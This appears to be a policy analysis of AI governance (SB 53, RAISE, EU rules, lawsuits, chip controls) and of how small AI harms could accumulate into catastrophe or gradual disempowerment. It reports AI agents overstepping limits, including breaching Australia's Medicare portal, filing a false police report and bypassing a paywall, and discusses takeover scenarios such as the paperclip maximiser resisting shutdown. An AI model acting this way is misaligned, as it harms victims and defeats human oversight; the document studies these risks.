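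| US discrimination and consumer law | Unequal treatment, unfair or deceptive business | Conduct, with or without AI | Agencies, states, private lawsuits | In force for decades |

### Passing a rule and reducing harm

A law prevents harm only if it takes effect, companies obey it, and obeying it makes them act more safely than they otherwise would. RAISE and the EU's high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet. SB 53 has, but outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, with New York's to follow in 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

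The state frontier laws look weakest at the last step. Both legislatures found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. SB 53 and RAISE make such frameworks mandatory, which could matter a lot if a company later wants to drop its framework because of competition. Until then, a company that follows a framework it had already published may not be changing much. Each company also sets its own danger thresholds, and a less ambitious framework is easier to obey. The promise about nuclear launch decisions was similarly easy to make, partly because it required so little.

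SB 53 was in force when OpenAI learned of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but the law probably didn't require OpenAI to report it to California. A reportable "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The agent hurt nobody, and according to public accounts it wasn't trying to deceive OpenAI. RAISE uses the same definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied to the breach either.

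Having few actors has clearly made oversight easier, though it hasn't made the rules strict. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with safety frameworks, which is a rough guide to how many developers the frontier rules cover. Wright and colleagues had to check more than 30 times as many employers to study one rule in one city. The AI Office reached both of the companies it was worried about with two letters.

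Rules for everyday uses have produced more enforcement, mainly because discrimination law is much older than AI. Their effects are also easier to measure. A regulator could send the same 1,000 applications through a company's hiring software every year, changing only the birth dates, and see whether older applicants do better than before. The settlement with iTutorGroup compensated people whom the company's software had already rejected, but one settlement isn't enough to tell whether older applicants now do better or how other employers responded.

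Regulators can't count the catastrophes a frontier law prevented, but they could track the frequency of events that could plausibly lead to one, such as agents escaping test environments or safeguards failing when testers ask for help with a weapon. If those rates fell at the companies the law covered and stayed flat elsewhere, that would be reasonable evidence that the law was working. Under the present definitions, however, California regulators won't learn of most of these events.

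### How the laws define catastrophe

SB 53 and RAISE define catastrophic risk in the same words. Their threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage applies to harm "arising from a single incident". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
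- commit a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude accumulated harm. If a model killed 40 people in each of 1,000 separate incidents, neither law would count the 40,000 deaths as a catastrophe, though both would count one incident with 51 deaths. Neither law defines "incident", so some cases are unclear. If one company's agents, acting alone, stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in a week, a court might treat this as a single $2 billion theft or as 100,000 separate thefts.

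Deleting "single incident" wouldn't bring most everyday harms within the definition, because the list of conduct would still keep them out. Wrongly refusing housing benefit isn't on it, however many people a model refuses. Nor is selling bonds, so a run on the banks that began with similar trading models would probably fall outside the definition even if it happened in one morning and cost $100 billion. (Both laws also ignore losses in the value of shares.)

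New York's lawmakers adopted this wording when they amended RAISE in March 2026. The version they first passed covered "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amendment lowered the number of victims required, so the law now covers smaller disasters, but as Cooley points out, it also specified that the harm must come from a single incident.

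The narrow definition is defensible. A reporting rule needs an event that somebody can report, and other laws, which both statutes leave in place, already deal with fraud and discrimination. The drawback is that developers don't have to estimate the combined effect of their models' small harms, and state offices don't have to request such an estimate.

The EU's definition of systemic risk covers risks that are significant, able to spread at scale and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. It sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Code of Practice lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, so harm that builds up over years could qualify.

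The specificity requirement undoes much of this. On the reading Hacker and colleagues find most convincing, a risk is systemic under the Act only if the newest models make it significantly worse than older models do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-year-old model and the newest one both wrongly mark down 5% of older job applicants. That isn't a systemic risk, even if employers use both models to screen millions of people, because the new model doesn't make it worse. But if the old model gives a would-be poisoner useful help once in 1,000 attempts and the new one does so once in ten, the risk qualifies.

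Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that older and smaller models can also do severe damage on a large scale. They also object that the definition makes a model's status depend on its rivals, so an older model may stop counting as systemically risky when better ones come out, even though people use it exactly as before. They would define systemic risk by its effects and decide separately which companies have extra duties, based on practical concerns such as sparing small firms. That seems right, because a government may have good reasons to regulate only the largest developers even if other models are also dangerous.

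The Code narrows the focus further by naming four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of them. A developer could still identify it through the Code's general process for finding risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the AI Office will give it much attention.

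Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to covering accumulated harm. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including their effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. These duties depend on how many people a service reaches, regardless of how advanced its technology is or whether the harm arrives in one event.

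Private auditing could fill some of the gap that the frontier laws leave. But Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for risks that can be linked directly to something a company did or failed to do, and they write that structural risks "are not a design target". Their examples of excluded risks include people gradually losing analytical skills and a society relying on AI so heavily that power cuts do more damage. They don't object to somebody else auditing such risks. They also compared their list of risks with 300 recent entries in an AI incident database, and found that it covered nearly all the serious incidents involving frontier AI. This offers some reassurance about incidents but none about structural risks, because people don't file incident reports about a gradual loss of skills across a profession.

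### A limit set in perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each time a company wanted to pass a limit, it would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

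perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum. For example, companies might agree not to go below 4 until they had shown adequate safeguards.

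The case for governing strategic risks needs a simple line, and this looks like one. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

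Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than for predicting text. A company that had reached the floor could switch to this kind of training, and its model might become a far better hacker while its perplexity stayed at 4. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. Measuring per character would fix this problem, but not the one with reinforcement learning.

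SB 53 contains some sensible tests for a line like this. When California's technology department recommends updates to the law's definitions, it has to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on computing operations does well on the first test because a company plans its training runs in advance, whereas it can only forecast perplexity. SB 53's threshold also counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, which closes the loophole that Kaplan describes. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and Hacker and colleagues report that the EU's threshold is already under review.

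So even companies that want a limit and have published the relevant numbers disagree about what to measure. But they disagree in public and with data, which rival armies don't do.

### Chips as a bottleneck

The United States has meanwhile acted unilaterally on hardware. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls covered chips that Chinese companies imported, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad.

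The rule may have a large effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The forecast is for a full cut-off, and a licensing rule may leave some access in place. Still, SB 53 is unlikely to slow a developer down by six months.

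Slowing a developer down doesn't necessarily make it safer, though. The chip rule doesn't require Moonshot to test its models, and it requires nothing of Moonshot's American competitors. American companies might use the time from a longer lead to be careful, or they might use it to extend the lead. The controls could also reinforce the loop Kilian describes, in which restrictions push China to build its own chips. That would eventually remove the bottleneck that makes this kind of rule possible.

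### Consumer law against catastrophe

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses a general California statute on unfair business practices, the sort of law people use against false advertising. It doesn't rely on SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce.

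The complaint cites both small harms that have already happened and the risk of enormous ones. It lists an agent that got into the Australian portal, another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a third that went around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the end of civilisation, and cites a share-registration filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning supports asking for an order now, because a right to compensation afterwards wouldn't be worth much if no insurer or company could pay for the damage.

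The small harms may matter more in court. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this statute have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A future catastrophe can't satisfy that test, so the nonprofits need a loss that has already happened, and none of the incidents above was obviously a loss to them. The remedy also raises difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. A judge could forbid the hacking immediately but would have to define superintelligence before forbidding its development, so even a sympathetic court might grant only an order against hacking. As of mid-November, no court had ruled.

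State governments are trying similar arguments. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and claims about ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, mainly over self-harm, and want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

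After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had many other reasons to be cautious that autumn. But if the lawsuit contributed, a case about children and chatbots did more to slow frontier development than either state's frontier law has visibly done.

General business law can also discourage companies from slowing AI development. A lawsuit from September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to do so, which may have harmed paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed two months later would be a similar agreement, made publicly. Unless a government authorised it, the companies might have to defend it in court. The kind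 of court order the nonprofits want would avoid that problem, because the companies would be stopping on a judge's instructions and not by agreement with each other.

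## How small harms could add up to systemic instability

California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws around single incidents, so a developer never has to total the small harms its models cause. How much that matters depends on how those harms accumulate. They might simply add up, but they might also wear down people's ability to cope, spread from one system to another, or make further harm more likely.

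### Four ways to accumulate

The simplest way for small harms to accumulate is by addition. Suppose a city's screening software wrongly refuses housing benefit to 1,000 people, and each refusal leaves the applicant with $5,000 in debts and moving costs. The total is $5 million, and another 1,000 refusals would add another $5 million. Harm of this kind can be very large and well worth preventing, but each refusal does the same damage regardless of how many came before it.

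Erosion of resilience is different, because people absorb harm with reserves that take time to refill. Suppose a charity in the same city can lend emergency rent to 40 families at a time, and each family repays after three months. With ten wrong refusals a month, the charity has 30 loans outstanding and can help every family. With 15 a month, it would need 45 loans, so it starts turning families away. Even at ten a month, it has only ten loans to spare if there is a flood.

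*Resilience* (2026), a paper on systemic risk, describes the same problem in larger systems. If recovery takes long enough, the next shock arrives while the system is still weak. Resilience can also erode without any visible harm. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, an expert on food and water security warns that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient. If software advised every farmer in a region to plant the same high-yielding wheat, harvests might improve for years, until a disease attacked that variety.

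In a cascade, one failure causes others in connected systems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that takes down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. AI adds another connection because many products rely on the same few models. A minor defect in one of those models could affect hospitals, banks and benefit offices on the same day.

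Harm can also reinforce itself. The city might retrain its software on past decisions, including the wrong ones, and the new version would then learn to refuse similar applicants. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar loop in housing, where algorithms that predict prices influence real prices, which then influence later predictions.

Feedback can make the order of events more important than their number. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed, so the same question from a chatbot may be harmless on the first day and risky a month later. They add that a later correction can weaken a harmful pattern. For example, if the city finds the wrong refusals before it retrains the software, the feedback loop never starts.

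Small harms can cause instability out of proportion to their sum only through erosion, cascades or feedback. These can work at very different speeds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts an error in an AI-run power grid, which could suddenly black out a society, with the slow polarisation that the paper links to social media algorithms.

### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

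Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis about existential risk from AI combines erosion, cascades and feedback. She contrasts it with the more familiar decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human).

Her main example of the decisive hypothesis is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Somebody tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and energy supplies because these help it make paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nobody is left who can resist.

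Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", and no AI system has to be especially powerful for this to happen. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but together they may change the climate irreversibly.

She traces how this could happen by drawing on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It divides the process into four stages: a perturbation, its propagation through a network, the amplification of its effects, and a transition in which the whole system changes state.

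To illustrate the stages, suppose several banks use the same AI model to detect fraud, and a faulty update makes it freeze thousands of innocent customers' accounts (perturbation). Rent and wage payments fail, so landlords and workers run short of cash too (propagation). Frightened customers rush to withdraw their money, which the model flags as suspicious, so it freezes more accounts (amplification). Eventually shops refuse cards and people keep their savings at home, and this continues after the banks fix the update (transition).

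The paperclip maximiser would go through the same stages, but from a single source and with access to almost everything at once. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt a particular cluster of institutions, and the disruptions make one another worse where the clusters meet. Kasirzadeh thinks society becomes less able to correct itself as this goes on. This is the most important assumption in her argument, because without it society could repair each disruption before the next arrived.

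### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

The scenario takes place in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. People censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc run separate financial and technological systems.

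Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

A wrongly refused housing benefit would be one of the small harms that build up slowly, and an attack on power grids is the trigger for systemic instability, so each makes the other more damaging.

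The trigger is also the scenario's weak point. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would kill a great many people even in a healthy society, so they are not the "modest perturbation" that Kasirzadeh argues could bring down a fragile one. For accumulation to be responsible for the collapse, a society that had accumulated less harm over the previous fifteen years would have to survive the same attack. That is plausible, since people who trust their government are more likely to follow instructions in an emergency, but the scenario doesn't establish it. One of its background conditions, the use of AI to design deadlier pathogens, could also cause a catastrophe on its own.

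A scenario can show how the steps might connect but not how likely they are, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate a probability. She thinks this route is no less plausible than a sudden takeover, but both could still be very improbable.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps to separate the contribution of the slow damage from that of the trigger. All of its numbers are invented. Let R be a society's resilience, on a scale from 0 to 100:

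R next period = R − h + r × (100 − R)

Here h is the harm done in each period, measured in points of resilience, and r is the recovery rate, the share of lost resilience that society restores in each period. Resilience stops changing when harm and recovery are equal, so it settles at

R = 100 − h / r

Suppose r is 0.1. Resilience then settles at 80 if h is 2, and at 40 if h is 6. Suppose also that most shocks are small and a few are huge, with sizes that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. The chance that a shock exceeds resilience is then e^(−R/20), which is 1.8% at a resilience of 80 and 13.5% at 40. Tripling the harm raises the chance that a shock overwhelms society more than sevenfold, so erosion can have a disproportionate effect even without cascades or feedback.

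Out of 1,000 shocks, about 135 would overwhelm the weakened society. About 18 of these would have overwhelmed the stronger society too, and the other 117 would overwhelm the weakened one only because of the accumulated harm. The attack in the MISTER scenario could belong to either group.

The decline would be easy to miss. If harm rises from 2 to 6 while resilience is at 80, resilience falls to 76 after one period, 64 after five and 54 after ten. Unless a large shock arrives during that time, daily life might seem much the same.

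If the recovery rate r doubles to 0.2 while harm h stays at 6, resilience returns to 70 and the chance that a shock exceeds it falls to 3.0%. Halving h instead would have the same effect, because the level at which resilience settles depends only on the ratio of h to r.

The model leaves out tipping points. If harm falls back to 2, resilience climbs back to 80. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, describes systems that recover more and more slowly as stress builds up, until the healthy state disappears and they drop into a worse one. They can then return only if the stress falls well below the level at which they dropped. For example, people might stop applying for benefits once the office wrongly refuses 6% of applicants, and start again only after it has kept the rate below 1% for years.

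### Making other disasters likelier

AI can also contribute to an existential catastrophe whose main cause is something else. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the term "existential risk factor" from Toby Ord. The term means a situation or event that may not itself be an existential risk but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

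Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map causal links from existing AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, permanent dictatorship and a future AI that nobody can control. Some links make a disaster more likely to begin. An AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear powers, or tempt developers to neglect safety. Others weaken the response to one. During a pandemic, people who have seen a lot of misinformation may refuse vaccines and ignore quarantines.

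In the model, misinformation that weakens the response lowers resilience, R, while an arms race makes large shocks more common. If the mean shock size rises from 20 to 25, the chance that a shock exceeds a resilience of 80 rises from 1.8% to 4.1%. If resilience also falls to 40, the chance is 20%.

The risk-factor argument is more modest than the accumulative hypothesis and easier to defend. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires many harms to interact until society crosses a threshold, while a risk factor only has to raise the probability of some known danger a little, and it doesn't have to grow over time. The argument's weakness is that almost anything might raise the probability of nuclear war a little, so the size of the effect is crucial.

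Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map links between AI's effects and sources of existential risk, but they don't measure how strong those links are. They tentatively consider tension between states the most important effect of AI to study because it bears on five of the six sources of risk in their map. They rate surveillance lower because it bears only on the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They rightly call such conclusions "speculative at best", since one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. They also set aside most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as by helping people respond to disasters, so their map can't show whether AI makes the world more dangerous overall.

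### Disempowerment without a shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a decline that needs no triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems can't function without people. People influence them deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

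In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their work enough to pay for it. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose both their income and their bargaining power, since a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software.

Governments could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend less on their citizens because they get most of their revenue from oil. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would also have less to lose by ignoring its voters. If AI ran its police and army, the government would no longer depend on officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

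Using one system to protect people from the others can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but people would now depend on the government for their food and rent. The government would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less political power. Companies would also have more money to spend on persuading the government to let them automate further.

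The economy might grow quickly throughout. In a milder outcome, people are well off but no longer have much say in anything. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future. The US Congress's definition covers only extinction, so disempowerment would count only if it eventually killed everyone.

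Some authors treat gradual disempowerment and the accumulative hypothesis as the same thing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control", which it defines as a build-up of disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in its example, people lose their jobs until they can't afford to live, and no critical event occurs. The difference affects which warning signs to look for. Someone worried about MISTER would look for blackouts, crashes and slow repairs, but gradual disempowerment could happen without them.

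Resilience may even be the wrong thing to measure. *Below the Surface* points out that a degraded state can be highly resilient. For example, an economy that AI systems ran for their own purposes might withstand storms and cyberattacks while doing nothing for people.

The model still works if R stands for human influence instead. Suppose h stays at 2, so no harm gets any worse, but people gradually lose the means to correct problems and r falls from 0.1 to 0.02. R then drifts from 80 towards zero without any shock, taking about 34 periods to fall to 40.

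How convincing this argument is depends mainly on whether AI will replace people in nearly everything, not just in many jobs. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, even as electricity and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking, whereas AI may take over the thinking too. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it doesn't show that people who lost their jobs would also give up their influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically in a simpler case, in which reliance on an AI's advice changes over time. Such equations can show that the loop is coherent, but not whether whole societies would follow it.

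### Would a collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh argues that a societal collapse today could be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations, because those civilisations were far less interconnected. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

The reply gives a reason why a modern collapse might spread everywhere, but not why the collapse would last forever. Covid is a poor example of permanence, since most of the disruption ended within a few years. Connections can also speed up recovery, because a country that still has electricity can send engineers and transformers to one that doesn't.

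*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formula that keeps the two claims apart. For an existential outcome that comes about through a catastrophe,

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity recovers from the catastrophe. (Gradual loss of human agency is a separate route in that paper.) Suppose, generously, that every shock that exceeds resilience in the model causes a global catastrophe, and that humanity would recover from 99% of these. At a resilience of 80, about one shock in 5,500 leads to permanent ruin. At 40, about one in 740 does. Accumulated harm has raised both the catastrophic and the existential risk sevenfold, but the existential risk is still only a hundredth of the catastrophic one.

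The harms that weaken a society before a catastrophe might also make it less likely to recover. If local knowledge disappears because people leave everything to AI, there may be nobody who can run a water system by hand. Suppose this loss of knowledge lowers Q from 99% to 90% as resilience falls from 80 to 40. One shock in 74 then leads to permanent ruin, about 74 times the original rate. This is probably the best argument for an existential version of the hypothesis, but it needs evidence about recovery, which the MISTER scenario can't provide because it ends before recovery could begin.

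Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which survives the objection from history. Past collapses are evidence that societies can fail and that a great many people can die when they do. A catastrophe that killed tens of millions and took eighty years to repair would be a good reason to care about accumulating harms, even if humanity were certain to recover.

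### Is the theory too complicated to use?

Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track thousands of small disruptions and predict their combined effect. She argues that the theory's complexity is an advantage because it reflects how complicated real societies are and can help people choose the right things to monitor, such as critical thresholds and early signs of instability. In her view, the paperclip story is simpler because it leaves out how AI interacts with the world. She wants researchers to test her hypothesis with computer simulations.

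Even if the theory is realistic, using it for monitoring requires knowing where the thresholds are, and Kasirzadeh leaves the question of how to set them to other work. Some complex systems give warning of a tipping point by fluctuating more and recovering more slowly as they approach it. But according to *Below the Surface*, such indicators have high false-alarm rates and often fail on real data.

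False alarms are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 societies are close to a tipping point, and an indicator flags 80% of these and 10% of the other 990. The indicator would raise 107 alarms, 99 of them false. A government that acted on every alarm would waste a lot of money and would probably soon start ignoring them.

A theory in which almost any harm could lead to almost any collapse is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the damage is still building up. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to pick a particular system and specify what should get worse. Recovery time is a promising measure because it depends on r. In the model, society makes up half of any shortfall in about seven periods if r is 0.1, but needs more than 13 if r is 0.05. A benefits office could track its own recovery time, without a model of the whole of civilisation,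 by recording how long it takes to clear the backlog after each software failure. If backlogs from failures of the same size took five days to clear one year, nine the next and twenty the year after, the office would be losing resilience.

The objection is fair against anyone who claims to predict a worldwide collapse, but much weaker against the narrower claim that a particular office, bank or power grid is becoming fragile.

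### Resistance and correction

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas in the past disruptive technology has repeatedly led people to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI.

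Jedlička also doubts that AI would affect every country in the same way. He thinks the European Union's rules on work and social security may help it absorb job losses that would cause more trouble elsewhere. People also respond to what they believe about AI, as well as to what it does. If enough voters expected a disaster, they might stop AI development before one could happen. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of sudden social change, caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough.

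The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and she leaves open the question of when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but expect that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. They all accept that societies correct themselves, but they disagree about how strong the correction is and whether it weakens over time.

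The model can represent the disagreement with one extra term. Suppose the harm in each period is h + k × (100 − R), so that it depends on how much resilience society has already lost. If k is positive, damage leads to more damage. If k is negative, people respond to damage by preventing some of the harm. Putting this into the model gives

R next period = R − h + (r − k) × (100 − R)

Reinforcing feedback therefore has the same effect as a lower recovery rate, and effective resistance the same effect as a higher one. The table shows the level at which resilience settles for different values of r − k, and the chance that a shock exceeds that level.

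| Net recovery rate (r − k) | Harm of 2 per period | Harm of 6 per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05: damage leads to more damage | 60 (5.0%) | Falls to zero without any shock |
| 0.10: no feedback | 80 (1.8%) | 40 (13.5%) |
| 0.15: moderate correction | 87 (1.3%) | 60 (5.0%) |
| 0.20: strong correction | 90 (1.1%) | 70 (3.0%) |

With a harm of 6, the outcome depends mostly on the net recovery rate. At 0.05, a society that starts with a resilience of 80 reaches zero in 32 periods. At 0.20, its resilience levels off at 70. Anyone who leaves out correction could therefore predict a collapse where there would only be some lasting damage, and Jedlička is right that this makes the scenarios less plausible as forecasts. But harm still matters when correction is included. Even in the bottom row, raising it from 2 to 6 nearly triples the chance that a shock overwhelms society.

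Differences between countries matter most for the existential version of this risk. Suppose the world consists of five blocs, each with a 10% chance of collapse. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all five happen is one in 100,000. If every bloc depends on the same few AI models and a single failure could bring down all five, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The real figure would lie in between and depend partly on whether countries keep some systems that don't share the same weaknesses.

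Resistance can also make things worse. Jedlička imagines political conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs to it, and he thinks such conflict could become violent. A protest that leads to unemployment insurance raises the recovery rate, but a civil war is another shock, probably larger than most of the harms that provoked it. Historical examples are an uncertain guide to which will happen. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, because societies have often escaped technological traps in the past, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape the next one.

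Some harms are also likely to be corrected faster than others. The Australian government announced plans for compulsory reporting about two months after OpenAI told it about the Medicare breach. That was a single incident with a date, a victim and a company to blame. Slow harms often have none of these. Li and colleagues point out that when someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, existing isolation may have led them to use it, or both. People can't organise against a harm until they have noticed it and agreed on its cause, so the recovery rate may be lowest for harms that accumulate unseen.

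## Evidence that harms from AI accumulate

On the accumulative pathway to catastrophe, harms must grow, weaken a system's capacity to recover, and spread to other systems. A rising count of incidents is evidence only that harms are growing.

Suppose three volunteers maintain a free program that thousands of products use, and they can fix 50 flaws a month. If people start reporting 60 flaws a month instead of 40, the backlog grows by ten every month, even though the volunteers can still fix as many as before. Their capacity to recover also falls if the work wears them out and they manage only 30 fixes a month. The harm spreads if attackers use an unfixed flaw to break into a hospital that runs the program.

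The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for growth, mainly in software security. There are a few signs of weakened capacity, mostly in small studies of people, and very little evidence of AI-caused harm spreading between systems. Bengio and colleagues discuss whether losses of personal autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and say that methods to detect such effects are lacking. (Their 2026 review also leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered and which are obvious candidates for slow harm.)

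### More flaws found, more flaws used

Software security has good data because each publicly recorded flaw gets an identification number and a date. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article for IT professionals, reports that one tracker had recorded 97,664 flaws for the year by 14 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

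Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that AI is finding familiar types of flaw in decades of old code. Many of these flaws were already there, so the doubled count doesn't mean software became twice as dangerous.

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, about 1.4% in 2026 by VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck describes this share as stable, so the number of flaws attackers use is rising with the total recorded. Three organisations keep separate lists of these exploited flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 to its list in 2025, and KIberblick gives 1,363 for 2026 by mid-November. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts additions to the list kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Greig's *Google* (2026) gives the totals from Google's threat researchers.

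| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | Up 103% |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | Up 54% |
| Exploited flaws, CISA | 224 | 324 by 27 November | Up 45% |
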